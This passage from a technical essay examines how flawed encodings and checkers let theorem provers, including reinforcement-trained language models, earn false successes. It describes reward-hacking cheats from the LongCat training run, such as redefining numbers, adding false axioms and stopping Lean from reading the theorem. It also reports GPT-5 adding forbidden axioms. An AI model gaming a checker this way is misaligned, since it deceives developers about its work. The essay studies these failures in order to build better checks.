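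In the 2007 case, type erasure made the prover confuse different things. Here the encoding hid similarities from the learner, and the only harm was that the system missed some proofs. The proofs it found were as reliable as the prover that produced them.

### Four conditions for an exploit

The 2007 case suggests that a flaw in an encoding becomes a learned exploit when four conditions hold together.

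1. Reach: a prover can get to the flaw within its search budget.
2. Breadth: the flaw helps to prove many different goals.
3. Acceptance: whatever counts successes accepts the resulting proofs.
4. Learning: the accepted proofs train the guide.

MaLARea met all of these conditions. One case cannot show that each is necessary, but other cases lack one or another and turn out differently.

A flaw that no search runs into produces no proofs, so the system behaves as if the encoding were sound. Sledgehammer's early users rarely met such flaws, because its filter chose few facts and so seldom chose a contradictory set. Later tests by Blanchette and colleagues indicate how much the number of facts can matter. They gave provers 15 seconds per problem, first with about 50 facts and then with about 500, and counted a proof from an unsound encoding only if a prover could find it again, from the same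 facts, with sound encodings. The table shows how many of 1,000 problems each prover solved at the two sizes. The middle encoding is also unsound, but it labels symbols that have several types, as Meng and Paulson's constant-typed translation does.

| Prover | All types erased (unsound) | Symbols labelled (unsound) | Guards where needed (sound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 319 → 170 | 330 → 355 | 336 → 355 |
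| SPASS | 289 → 136 | 316 → 321 | 314 → 296 |
| Vampire | 328 → 318 | 335 → 396 | 328 → 349 |
| Z3 | 295 → 247 | 323 → 358 | 317 → 363 |
| Alt-Ergo | 268 → 268 | 275 → 218 | 295 → 273 |

With all types erased, the extra facts roughly halved the results of E and SPASS. Blanchette and colleagues do not explain the drop. A likely cause is that more facts put more contradictions within reach, and a prover that stopped at one never found the legitimate proof. This cannot be the full explanation, since Alt-Ergo lost nothing under erasure and did worse with the other two encodings. The middle column shows that an unsound encoding can do as well as a sound one when the flaw is hard enough to reach and a check removes the bad proofs.

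Being out of reach is unreliable protection for a flaw, however, because learning changes what a system can reach. Suppose three facts out of 40,000 contradict one another. If a system drew 128 facts at random, the chance of drawing all three would be about one in 30 million. But if a learner succeeds once by luck and then ranks those three facts at the top, it will include them every time. Real systems don't select facts at random, but learning has the same kind of effect on them. Whether a flaw is within reach therefore depends on the luckiest attempt in the whole run, because one success is enough to start this process.

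A flaw without breadth yields false successes on only a few goals. The erased fact about natural numbers is an example, as long as no facts about negative numbers accompany it. A learner will discover that this fact "proves" certain claims about integers and will recommend it for similar ones. It has no reason to recommend the fact for goals about lists, where it doesn't help produce a proof. The damage is therefore limited to one subject, but its size depends on the goals. On a benchmark devoted to integer inequalities, a narrow flaw could account for most of the score.

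Isabelle's kernel does not accept proofs that rely on a contradiction introduced by the encoding. If the system trains only on proofs that have passed reconstruction, finding such a contradiction brings the learner no reward, however often the prover does it. Blanchette and colleagues acknowledge that their own version of the check also rejected a few sound proofs, which they describe as a practical drawback of unsoundness. The learner still fails on every goal where the prover stops at a contradiction, but this gives it an incentive to choose other facts that might lead to an accepted proof.

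Finally, when nobody trains on the results, a flaw causes measurement error, and the size of that error depends on how often an ordinary search happens to meet the flaw. The 2003 trial that re-proved Mizar theorems from the facts cited in their original proofs had a partly faulty translation and no learner choosing the facts. Its false successes made the 41 per cent figure less certain, but finding one did not make the next more likely. The error can still be large if the flaw is easy to reach. If E and SPASS could easily have found the 2007 contradiction, they would have "solved" every problem in the first round, before MaLARea had learned anything.

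Even one false success requires both reach and acceptance. Breadth and learning determine how far false successes spread. Removing acceptance is better than removing reach because it does not depend on the prover remaining weak.

### Is harmlessness a property of the encoding at all?

An obvious objection is that "harmless" describes the prover, the budget, or the year of the test rather than the encoding. If a flaw does harm only when a prover can reach it, the same encoding is harmless with a slow prover and harmful with a fast one.

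The objection is right that exploitability depends on the encoding, the search, the goals, the rule for accepting results and the way of training, but it is wrong about soundness. If a set of translated axioms has a model, no prover that reasons correctly will derive a contradiction from it, whatever its budget or training. The convention that 2/0 = 0 was harmless for the provers of the 1990s and will be harmless for their successors, because the argument that it is harmless doesn't depend on the prover.

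As computers get faster, libraries grow and guides improve, more of an unsound encoding's false theorems tend to come within reach. With a sound encoding, the same changes produce more real proofs. A test that finds no exploit is therefore good evidence about today's system but weak evidence about next year's, unless the encoding is sound or backed by a check. It seems best to call an encoding harmless only if it has one of those two protections, and otherwise to say that nobody has exploited it yet.

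This reply has limits. The model test shows only that an encoding adds no contradiction, not that the original axioms had none. A soundness proof also covers only the encoding's definition, which may differ from the program that people run. Blanchette and colleagues describe such a difference in Sledgehammer. Their theory allows the translation to omit the type of natural numbers if the exported facts imply that there are infinitely many of them. The program omits it whenever Isabelle's library implies this, even if the exported facts do not.

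Suppose the goal is that two different natural numbers exist, and one exported fact is that two states, *on* and *off*, are different. The negated goal is that all natural numbers are equal. Without types, the prover can apply this to *on* and *off* and report a contradiction. The goal is true, but the proof treats the states of a switch as numbers, so Isabelle cannot replay it. Exporting the missing facts about numbers would make a proper proof possible, but the prover could still find the absurd one. Blanchette and colleagues say that such cases rarely arise in practice. Paulson went further in 2022 and wrote that unsoundness was "completely gone". Even if he is right, reconstruction is still worthwhile because it protects against errors in the program as well as errors in the theory.

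### A contradiction that only a very long search would reach

The hardest case for any such distinction is an encoding with a contradiction that no prover has come close to deriving. The encoding is unsound by the definition, and every statement follows from it, but the proofs that provers find may all be fine. A proof uses only a few of the axioms. If the original statements that those axioms encode prove the original goal, a contradiction elsewhere in the library does not affect the proof.

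How safe such an encoding is depends on why the contradiction is hard to reach. The contradiction may take only a handful of steps to derive, but the few facts it needs are scattered among tens of thousands. This seems to have been the situation in 2007, when ordinary search would have missed the inconsistency in some of the problems. A learner that selects facts removes this obstacle, and the contradiction then becomes the shortest route to any goal.

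The right facts may instead be easy to find but the derivation from them very long, in which case knowing which facts to use helps much less. MaLARea gave its provers a list of axioms but no advice about steps, so it would have had to repeat the whole derivation for every goal, and a legitimate proof would usually have been quicker.

Systems that guide individual steps also remove some of this protection. Suppose a prover faces ten possible inferences at each step and the contradiction is twelve steps away. An unguided search may have to try a trillion (10¹²) sequences. A guide that reliably narrows the ten choices to two leaves 4,096 (2¹²). Measured gains have been smaller. Urban and Vyskočil describe MaLeCoP, a prototype that uses a learner's advice during the search and, in a preliminary test, reduced the number of inferences by a factor of 20 on average. The advice took about 1,000 times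 as long as a basic inference, so it could be used only at crucial points. These figures come from ordinary theorems, and a guide trained on such theorems may not help find a contradiction unlike any of them.

Stored lemmas could shorten the path further. Urban and Vyskočil suggest that future systems should extract lemmas from their proofs and add them to the facts used for later problems. If the long derivation passes through false statements that are useful in their own right, the system could prove one while working on one goal and reuse it on another. It would then approach the contradiction through several short searches, with a reward for each, instead of one long search.

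A failed search does not rule out a remote contradiction. A complete prover will eventually find any contradiction that exists, but no general procedure can confirm that there is none. Programs such as Mace and Paradox can sometimes prove that a small set of facts is consistent by finding a finite model. They cannot do this for a library that contains the natural numbers, because all its models are infinite. Someone who has test results but no proof of soundness therefore cannot tell an encoding with a remote contradiction from a sound one.

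It is more practical to check each proof by reconstructing it than to try to certify the whole encoding. Reconstruction works even if the translated axioms are inconsistent, and it will reject any proof that depends on the remote contradiction.

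## How training turns a rare flaw into the usual route

Ordinary search usually misses a contradiction hidden in a large library, and a prover that finds one by chance keeps no record of it for the next problem.

A learner such as MaLARea counts the successful proofs in which an axiom appeared, but does not penalize the axiom for being present in failed attempts. Later versions also learn from models found after failed attempts, but a contradictory set of axioms has no model. An attempt that includes the whole set either succeeds or runs out of time, and the timeout does not count against the axioms.

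Because a contradiction serves every goal, the axioms behind it can collect credit in every subject, and they come to look relevant to everything.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A system has 1,000 problems, 100 in each of ten subjects, and a library of several thousand axioms, three of which contradict one another. In round one it has no experience and solves 65 problems. It solves 60 properly, six in each subject. It solves the other 5, each in a different subject, by chance through the three contradictory axioms.

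Suppose the six proper proofs in each subject use only axioms from that subject. One axiom appears in four of the proofs, two appear in three each, four appear in two each, and a dozen appear in one each. The most used legitimate axiom in any subject then appears in 4 of the library's 65 proofs, or 6.2 per cent, while each of the three contradictory axioms appears in 5, or 7.7 per cent. After one round, the contradictory axioms are the three most used in the library.

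The learner is a naive Bayes classifier that looks only at a goal's subject. It gives each axiom the score

t × (s + 1) / (t + 10),

where t is the number of proofs that used the axiom and s is the number of those proofs in the goal's subject. The fraction estimates how likely a proof that uses the axiom is to come from this subject. Adding 1 and 10 prevents the score from dropping to zero in a subject where the axiom has no record.

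For a new goal, an axiom from the goal's own subject scores 1.43 if it appeared in four of the subject's proofs, 0.92 if it appeared in three, 0.50 if in two and 0.18 if in one. The three contradictory axioms each score 5 × 2/15 = 0.67 in the five subjects where they have led to a success, so they rank fourth to sixth. In the other five subjects they each score 5 × 1/15 = 0.33 and rank eighth to tenth.

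In round two, the prover receives the top eight axioms for each unsolved problem. In five subjects, these include all three axioms needed for the contradiction. If the prover can derive the contradiction from eight axioms in the time allowed, it solves all 465 remaining problems in those subjects. In the other five subjects, the top eight include only one of the three axioms, so the prover can't derive the contradiction. To keep the arithmetic simple, we ignore any further proper proofs.

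The learner then trains on 530 proofs, 470 of which use the contradictory axioms. Even in a subject where these axioms have never succeeded, they now score 470 × 1/480 = 0.98, and only one local axiom ranks higher. In round three, the learner solves all the remaining problems.

| After round | Problems solved | Through the contradiction | Share of proofs using the three axioms | Their rank in five subjects | Their rank in the other five |
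|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 5 | 7.7% | 4th to 6th | 8th to 10th |
| 2 | 530 | 470 | 88.7% | 1st to 3rd | 2nd to 4th |
| 3 | 1,000 | 940 | 94.0% | 1st to 3rd | 1st to 3rd |

The system reports a perfect score, but it has solved only 60 problems.

After round one, a valid lemma with the same record of five proofs in five subjects would have the same score as a contradictory axiom, and the learner would recommend it just as strongly. Their results would differ in round two, when the lemma helps with some of the problems and the contradiction solves every problem it reaches. The naive Bayes formula works correctly throughout, but the system wrongly counts the five false proofs as successes. Reconstruction would have rejected them and left the three axioms with no record.

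The outcome also depends on how widely the system searches. If round one had produced one chance success instead of five, the contradictory axioms would have ranked between 35th and 49th in that subject, and a prover that always received eight axioms would never have received them together. But MaLARea's lists grew to as many as 128 axioms, and 64 would have been enough to include them.

### When the learner writes the proofs

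Many recent provers are language models that write whole proofs. Their developers often train them by reinforcement learning, in which the model (called the policy) makes many attempts, a program rewards some of them, and training makes the rewarded ones more probable. He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, apply a common algorithm of this kind, GRPO, to proofs in Lean. The policy writes a group of proofs of one theorem. Proof i gets a reward rᵢ of 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 if not, and the algorithm computes its advantage,

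Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training raises the probability of proofs with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. He et al. used groups of 32 proofs. If one proof in a group passes, its advantage is about 5.6, and each of the others gets −0.18. If half of them pass, each passing proof gets 1 and each failing proof gets −1.

This formula does not depend on why a proof passed. On a theorem the policy cannot prove honestly, a cheat may be the only success in its group, and it then receives the full 5.6. If all 32 attempts pass, every advantage is zero, so the advantages no longer reinforce or discourage a cheat that always works.

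Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, and that the harm depends less on how often the checker errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error. They draw partly on experiments by Egashira and colleagues, who trained models on arithmetic with a checker that wrongly accepted any answer containing a certain trigger. When the trigger was the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent under a correct checker. When it was the opening "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3 per cent. The models did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The damage tracked the product of how often the model produced the trigger before training and how much advantage the trigger then brought.

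A low error rate at the start is therefore little reassurance. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training as natural selection among types of answer. It finds that wrong answers die out if the checker accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, assuming that the error rate stays the same as the policy changes. The invented example easily meets the first condition in round one, when the system wrongly recorded a success on 5 of the 940 problems for which it found no proper proof, an error rate of about half a per cent. But it doesn't meet the assumption, because every proof from the contradictory axioms passes, and the error rate rises as the learner chooses those proofs more often.

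### What can hold an exploit back

Reinforcement learning does not always amplify a flaw. Developers often add a penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour, and Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, start from a known result about the best possible policy under such a penalty:

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

Here π₀(y | x) is the probability that the original model gives answer y to problem x, r is the reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. All accepted answers have the same reward, so the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. The fraction of a theorem's accepted proofs that are spurious, say one in thirteen, is therefore the same after training as before.

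Actual training approaches this optimum only roughly, and some developers leave the penalty out. He et al. found another effect that can slow the spread of a rare flaw. They compared the probabilities of accepted proofs for 800 theorems before and after training, and found that GRPO tended to reinforce proofs that were already likely and almost never reinforced the rarest ones. They wanted to correct this because a rare proof may be the only one the model has for a hard theorem. With a larger reward for unlikely proofs and a second pass over each batch, their model solved 8,065 of 9,600 training problems, compared with 7,860 under ordinary GRPO. Their method assumes that the checker is perfect. If it isn't, a rare proof that exploits a flaw in the checker would also earn the larger reward.

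Li and colleagues also tested how much it matters whether the same flaw works on many problems. They trained a tiny network on 64 single-digit multiplications, with a checker that accepted the correct answer and exactly one wrong answer for each. In some runs every problem had its own accepted wrong answer, and in others all 64 shared one. The checker's error rate was the same in both cases.

Before training, wrong answers made up about 13 per cent of what the checker accepted, averaged over the problems. After training with GRPO, this share fell by 10 percentage points when each problem had its own wrong answer and rose by 66 points when all the problems shared the same one. The results differed because the problems share the network's parameters. When the checker accepts a wrong answer on one problem, training makes that answer more likely on the others, and when the checker rejects it,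 training makes it less likely. When the researchers gave every problem its own copy of the network, the difference disappeared.

Much the same happens with a contradiction, which also works on every problem. But in this experiment rejections make a wrong answer less likely, whereas nothing lowered an axiom's count in the invented example. A narrow flaw may therefore stop being exploited under reinforcement learning, though a learner that only counts successes would keep recommending it.

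In the same experiment, Li and colleagues also compared two corrections to a checker, each of which removed the same number of errors. At the higher of two learning rates, removing the wrong answer shared by all problems left the network 38 points more accurate than removing the scattered wrong answers. At the lower rate, the gap was 8 points. These results are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. The network had only about 100,000 parameters, and the researchers had planted the wrong answers in its earlier training. With a different optimiser and a cautious learning rate, the average rise for the shared answer was no larger than its margin of error, and very large steps amplified even the isolated wrong answers.

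### A full-scale training run

In March 2026, the Chinese company Meituan released a prover whose training had gone wrong in this way. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) describes a language model with 560 billion parameters, about 27 billion of them active at a time, that writes proofs in Lean 4 and can run Lean and revise its work as it goes. For technical reasons, the team left out the penalty for departing from the original model, so the reassuring formula above does not apply to this run.

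The reward came from an existing open-source pipeline that checked whether Lean compiled the proof without errors or gaps and whether the target theorem was still the assigned one. The policy could edit everything else in the file, because a long proof needs helper lemmas, definitions and imported libraries.

Around the 80th training step, the share of attempts that passed rose sharply. The team became suspicious and found that the model was using the editable part of the file to cheat. They sorted the cheats into nine patterns. Some changed the meaning of the theorem without changing its wording, by redefining a number or concept it mentions. For example, in a problem about the divisors of 2025ⁿ − 15ⁿ, an earlier line could define 2025 as 15, making the difference 0, which every positive integer divides. Other cheats added a false axiom or a contradictory assumption, which made the theorem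 provable because anything follows from a contradiction. Others interfered with how Lean processed the file, for example by making it stop reading before the theorem or by switching off the safeguards against circular reasoning.

Several of these tricks work on any theorem without changes. A false axiom can be used to prove any goal, as the contradiction was in 2007, and a command to stop reading works on any file.

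The team repaired the reward with a program that converts Lean code into a syntax tree (a structured outline of its parts) and compares the proof's tree with the original problem's to detect forbidden changes. They then resumed training from step 80 and concluded from the repaired run's pass rates that they had effectively suppressed the cheating. They also had a model from each run write proofs for 1,024 training problems and counted how many passed as they added each check.

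| Checks applied | Original reward, step 100 | Repaired reward, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Lean compiles the proof | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
| Target theorem unchanged as well | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
| Syntax-tree comparison as well | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

By the original standard, the cheating model was close to perfect and far ahead of the repaired one, but the syntax-tree comparison put the repaired model ahead. It rejected 713 of the cheating model's 999 apparent successes. An obvious precaution, checking that the target theorem was unchanged, had caught only 4.

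The cheating model also produced far fewer valid proofs than the repaired one, 286 compared with 499. It may have lost some of its ability, or it may have cheated on problems it could have solved honestly. This comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and without the same count at step 80, it also doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the cheating model's decline rather than the repaired model's progress.

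After 16 steps of training without any reward for cheating, the repaired model apparently still cheated. The syntax-tree comparison rejected 203 (29 per cent) of its 702 proofs that had passed the first two checks, though some of these may be harmless proofs that broke a strict rule. The comparison also detects only the kinds of change that its designers thought to forbid, and they derived its nine patterns from the proofs of one cheating model.

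The run is good evidence that training can spread an exploit until it accounts for most of a large prover's apparent successes. But it is a single run of one model, measured by the model's own developers on problems from its training set. The flaw was in the harness, which let the policy rewrite what surrounded the theorem, not in Lean's logic. The run therefore doesn't show that a language model would find a contradiction hidden among a library's axioms, as MaLARea did. According to *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026), a different prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, did exploit a bug in Lean itself, in version 4.9.0.

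### Exploits that outlast the run

Fixing the reward does not remove flawed proofs that the system has already saved. Like MaLARea, the LongCat team's system learns from its own successes. Each round's accepted proofs become examples for the next model to imitate. When a problem has several proofs, the system favours shorter ones and those that needed fewer calls to Lean. This is sensible for genuine proofs, but cheats are often short, so any that passed the checks would have an advantage.

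*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses an arithmetic task that measures separately whether an answer is right and whether it passes the tests. Even when only about 1 per cent of the examples that a model learned to imitate contained cheating, the behaviour could resurface in later reinforcement learning. Gupta and Joshi report that it resurfaced strongly in two of the six models that had seen such examples, both from the Qwen family, while the other four cheated little or not at all. Selecting the examples by whether the answer was right, instead of whether it passed the tests, removed the inherited cheating.

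## False axioms in proof libraries and axioms written by the model

In the LongCat run, the policy added false axioms to its own files. A prover does not always need to add one, because some working libraries already contain an axiom that proves everything, put there on purpose.

### Placeholders that prove anything

Someone formalising a long proof often wants to leave a step for later. Lean provides "sorry" for this. A library can also provide its own placeholder by declaring an axiom that asserts False, a statement that should have no proof. The axiom can then be used to fill any gap.

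*Graph2Tac* (Blaauwbroek, Olšák and colleagues, 2024) lists four such axioms in packages for Coq, the proof assistant now called Rocq. *Tlc* declares False as an axiom named `skip_axiom`. *Quickchick*, a tool for testing programs, names the same axiom `ignore_generator_proofs`, which suggests that its developers wanted to skip some proofs about the code that generates test data. *Hott* defines a type with no elements, then declares an axiom that supplies an element of it.

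The fourth package, *haskell*, has a constant called `undefined` that belongs to every type. In the programming language Haskell, `undefined` is a useful placeholder for missing code, and a program containing it crashes only if it needs the value. In Coq, however, a proof of a statement is a value whose type is that statement, so `undefined` is a proof of every statement.

People who work with these packages can tell from the names, or from experience, that a finished theorem should not depend on such an axiom, but nothing in the formal text records this. Coq treats `skip_axiom` the same way as the law of excluded middle, which many users add as an axiom to get classical logic, and its kernel correctly accepts proofs that use either.

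### What Graph2Tac did with the placeholders

Graph2Tac is a neural network that suggests the next step of a Coq proof, including which lemmas to cite. Blaauwbroek and colleagues tested it on whole packages absent from its training data, which contained unfamiliar definitions. To handle these, they trained an additional network that converts the structure of a new definition, theorem or axiom into a list of 128 numbers. Graph2Tac uses these numbers to assess whether the item would help with the current goal.

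They compared several versions. The main one uses only the structure of a new item, and another also uses its name. A baseline lacks the additional network and gives each new item random numbers. They also tested a much simpler solver that looks up similar situations in recent proofs and copies the steps taken there.

After the tests, they found that some solvers had used the placeholders in three of the test packages. The table shows how many test theorems each solver proved this way, with a five-minute limit per theorem.

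| Package | Axiom | Solver | Theorems | Share of package's test theorems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| haskell | `undefined` | Structure only | 3 | 1.7% |
| haskell | `undefined` | Structure and names | 8 | 4.6% |
| haskell | `undefined` | Baseline | 13 | 7.5% |
| hott | `No_Empty_admitted` | Structure only | 9 | 1.8% |
| hott | `No_Empty_admitted` | Copying recent steps | 2 | 0.4% |
| tlc | `skip_axiom` | Structure only | 192 | 38.4% |
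| tlc | `skip_axiom` | Structure and names | 5 | 1.0% |
| tlc | `skip_axiom` | Baseline | 25 | 5.0% |

On *tlc*, the version without names seemed far better than the version with names, mostly because it used `skip_axiom` on 187 more of the 500 theorems, a difference of 37 percentage points. By comparison, the additional network raised the share of theorems proved in the main results from 17.4 to 26.1 per cent.

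Blaauwbroek and colleagues called the discovery of the axiom "impressive" but acknowledged that it made their results hard to evaluate. Their main results exclude *tlc*, and the version without names still came slightly ahead. They also excluded *hott*, because it replaces the standard library that a competing tool needs. They warn that excluding these two packages heavily influences the final figures. They kept *haskell*, and since the baseline had used `undefined` most often there, any remaining distortion probably makes the additional network look slightly less useful than it is.

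In a separate comparison they kept *tlc* but removed every theorem that any solver had proved with an inconsistent axiom. This is fairer than the raw count, but it also discards other solvers' proofs of those theorems that didn't use the axiom. It also leaves unknown how many of the 192 theorems the version without names could have proved properly, because a solver stops as soon as it has a proof. Rerunning the test without the axiom would answer that question.

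The version that ignores names may have used the axiom so much more than the others because *quickchick* was part of the training data. The placeholder in *quickchick* has the same structure as `skip_axiom`, and the network that ignores names gives items with identical structure the same numbers. If proofs in *quickchick* relied on the placeholder, Graph2Tac could have learned to cite it and then treated `skip_axiom` as the same thing. Including names distinguishes the two axioms. This would not explain why the version with names used `skip_axiom` less often than the baseline, which had only random numbers.

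This case meets three of the four conditions that the 2007 experiment suggested for a learned exploit: the axiom was easy to reach, it worked for every goal, and Coq accepted the proofs. The fourth was missing because Graph2Tac did not train on its own successes during the test. Training only on other people's proofs was still enough for it to produce false successes on 38 per cent of the *tlc* package. If the researchers had trained a successor on the results, those 192 proofs would have been examples of how to prove theorems in the package.

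Reconstruction would not have helped here, because `skip_axiom` was in the library itself and did not arise in translation.

### Contradictions in ontologies

Other libraries contain false axioms by mistake. The best-documented examples come from ontologies, which are large collections of concepts with axioms about how they relate. One of them, SUMO, is meant to let computers draw everyday conclusions. It has about 20,000 concepts and 80,000 handwritten statements on subjects from set theory to the weather.

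Provers have been finding contradictions in such collections for two decades. Voronkov (2006) adapted the prover Vampire to SUMO and an ontology about terrorism, and used the inconsistencies found in them to assess their quality. Pease and Schulz write in *Contradiction Detection and Repair in a Large Theory* that SUMO's developers find a few more contradictions each year as provers improve. They also recall that in a prover competition, systems that could not find a contradiction in a whole ontology found one when given a goal to prove. The systems used the goal to select a small set of related axioms, where the contradiction was easier to find.

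Schulz, Sutcliffe and colleagues, in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Large First-Order Knowledge Bases*, turned this observation into a search method that needs no goal. They pick a symbol, take axioms that mention it, add others that a filter connects to them, and give the prover E a few seconds to derive a contradiction. E found contradictions in 653 of 48,600 subsets of SUMO. All of them used one faulty definition of the union of two sets, which had "instance" instead of "member". The method also found two inconsistencies in part of OpenCyc, another ontology, one of which involved axioms that confused temporal objects with geographical regions. The method found none in the Mizar library.

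Some contradictions take many more steps to derive. Pease and Schulz describe one that took Vampire 120 steps and involved both the United Nations and cyclones in the Southern Ocean. An axiom stated that anything located in an air stream is a gas. SUMO classifies the United Nations as a physical thing that cannot be a gas, and with further axioms this led to a contradiction. The developers fixed it by restricting the axiom to *parts* of an air stream, since a bird can be in an air stream without being a gas.

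None of these searches used a learned guide. Schulz and colleagues chose a fixed filter because common-sense ontologies consist mainly of definitions and axioms, whereas the strongest learned methods need a large body of earlier proofs. Ontology Portal's *The Annual SUMO Reasoning Prizes at CASC* records that MaLARea took second prize on SUMO problems in 2008, but one cannot tell from the ranking whether any of its proofs came from a contradiction. The ontology cases are therefore evidence that large handwritten libraries contain accidental contradictions that ordinary provers can reach, but they are not further examples of learned exploitation.

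The main difference from 2007 is that when a prover finds a contradiction, SUMO's developers repair the axioms responsible, whereas MaLARea promoted them. The developers consider a proof vacuous if it doesn't use its goal.

An ontology can be free of contradictions and still be incorrect. *Automated Consistency Checking of Expressive Ontologies* (Benzmüller and Ziener, 2013) points out that a translation can be consistent without being faithful to the original. When a language model translates a problem and then proves the result, it controls both steps.

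### When the model writes the axioms

Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, tested whether language models take advantage of this control. They gave 303 logic problems in English to two models from 2025, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Each problem has a few premises and a conclusion, and the model has to decide whether the conclusion is true, false or uncertain. It declares the premises as axioms in Lean, states the conclusion as a theorem, and tries to prove the theorem or its negation.

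They define "formalization gaming" as translation errors that allow a proof to compile when a faithful translation would not, so a mistranslation that prevents a proof does not count as gaming. The definition makes no claim about intent.

In most of the tests, the model wrote the axioms, theorem and proof in one pass, under three conditions. In the first, it could choose its answer. In the second, the researchers instructed it to prove a specified answer or report failure, and ran every problem once in each direction. The third added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough and omitted the example of a model reporting failure.

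There is no single correct translation to compare against, so Kim and colleagues looked for two indirect signs: a proof of a wrong answer, and proofs of both answers to the same problem. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, then judged whether the translations behind the flagged proofs were faithful.

Between 87 and 99 per cent of the outputs compiled, yet Kim and colleagues found "no evidence of systematic gaming" in these tests. When the models could choose freely, they answered "uncertain" in 27 to 43 per cent of cases, and 94 to 98 per cent of their definite answers were correct. When told to prove something that did not follow, they usually reported failure. The judge examined 124 wrong answers and found that 95 came from faithful translations. The hint seemed to make unfaithful translations somewhat more common. They accounted for 17 of 49 wrong answers with the hint and 12 of 75 without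 it, but these numbers are small.

A further test separated the two tasks. The model first wrote the axioms and the theorem, with "sorry" in place of a proof. In a second stage, it received this file with instructions to supply the proof without changing the axioms or theorem. The researchers compared the two files to detect changes.

GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 attempts, and DeepSeek-R1 did so once. After excluding two cases with faulty problems, the judge classified GPT-5's additions as follows.

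| What GPT-5 added | Cases |
|---|---|
| The conclusion itself | 59 |
| Common knowledge missing from the premises | 17 |
| A claim with no basis in the premises or common knowledge | 13 |
| An axiom that created a contradiction | 12 |
| A mistranslation | 2 |
| Nothing unfaithful | 2 |

GPT-5 tended to add axioms after failed attempts. On problems where it added an axiom in some runs but not in others, the runs with an added axiom took 2.06 attempts on average, compared with 1.31 for the others. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the test's design may have induced some of the unfaithfulness. The first stage ran without regard to which answer was provable, so the second stage sometimes required a proof of something that did not follow, and the model could not go back and revise the translation.

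DeepSeek-R1's errors came earlier, in the translation. In one problem, a premise states that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. GPT-5 translated the premise as a claim about a place and the conclusion as a claim about an event. Without a rule connecting the two, it could not prove the conclusion, so it added the conclusion as an axiom. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a claim about the last Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. Its reasoning included a remark that this reading would make the theorem trivial, but the model used the reading anyway and answered "true", which was correct. The judge did not flag the translation.

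The contrast between the models is informative, but the evidence is stronger for GPT-5 than for DeepSeek-R1. Comparing two files gives a count of GPT-5's additions, but there is no comparable count of DeepSeek-R1's mistranslations, which by definition escape detection. When the researchers checked 50 of the judge's decisions by hand, they found six subtle errors that it had missed. They caution that the one-pass results may contain similar unfaithful translations, so their main finding is that they saw no evidence of systematic gaming, which does not rule it out.

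This finding is compatible with the LongCat run, where only proofs that passed earned a reward. Kim and colleagues did not train their models on the results, and they accepted "uncertain" or "failure" as an answer. The comparison suggests that the reward and training caused much of the gaming in the LongCat run, although the models and problems also differed.

### Does using an existing axiom count as gaming?

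It is debatable whether Graph2Tac's 192 proofs belong in the same category as GPT-5's additions. GPT-5 changed a file after being told to leave the axioms alone. One could argue that in Graph2Tac's case the benchmark was at fault rather than the solver, because Graph2Tac had to prove theorems from whatever the package supplied, which included `skip_axiom`, and no rule excluded it. If a human author's own proof of a theorem depended on a placeholder, a solver that cited the same placeholder would only have matched the author.

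Kim and colleagues' handling of their own data supports this view. Seven of their problems had contradictory premises, such as that James works in the lab and that he does not. A prover can derive both answers from a faithful translation of these premises, so the researchers excluded the problems as dataset errors and did not count the proofs against the models. Their definition of gaming would not cover Graph2Tac either, because Graph2Tac did not translate anything.

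But a system can game a specification without breaking a rule, as MaLARea did. The *tlc* test was meant to measure how well a solver finds proofs, and an argument from `skip_axiom` would have proved the negation of each theorem equally well. The 192 proofs met the literal task but not that purpose, so they are specification gaming, even though the fault lay entirely in the solver's input.

The remedy depends on where the axiom came from. Coq and Lean can both list the axioms a proof depends on, so a harness can reject any proof that uses an axiom outside an approved list. This check would have caught `skip_axiom` and would also catch the axioms GPT-5 added to an approved file. It would not catch DeepSeek-R1's premise about the Olympics, which was in the file from the start. To notice that error, someone has to compare the Lean axiom with the English sentence.

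## Formal statements that do not say what was meant

Even with consistent axioms and a valid proof, a formal theorem may not mean the same thing as the informal statement it is supposed to encode. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a Google DeepMind collection of research problems stated in Lean, calls this a misformalisation and distinguishes three causes. The translator may get a clear informal statement wrong. The informal statement may omit something readers take for granted, such as the exclusion of a trivial case. Or the informal statement may differ from what its author meant. The collection's maintainers have fixed 291 misformalisations, of which at least 83 per cent were translation errors.

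### Vacuous, weaker and different theorems

How the formal theorem differs from the intended one matters more for a prover than where the error came from. Ammanamanchi and colleagues collected many examples from Lean benchmarks, including the three below.

A vacuous theorem holds only because nothing satisfies its hypotheses. One of the 5,560 problems in the FormalMath benchmark concerns a sequence in which, for every positive n, the terms a_d for all divisors d of n add up to 2ⁿ. The task is to prove that n divides aₙ. The Lean version omits the condition that n is positive, so the hypothesis also covers n = 0. Lean's library defines the set of divisors of 0 as empty, so the hypothesis requires an empty sum, which is 0, to equal 2⁰, which is 1. No sequence meets this condition, so the theorem is vacuous.

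Other formal statements are weaker than the original problems. A problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for a proof of an inequality about the side lengths of a triangle and then asks when equality holds. Several versions of the benchmark miniF2F contain only the inequality, so a prover can get full marks without determining when equality holds.

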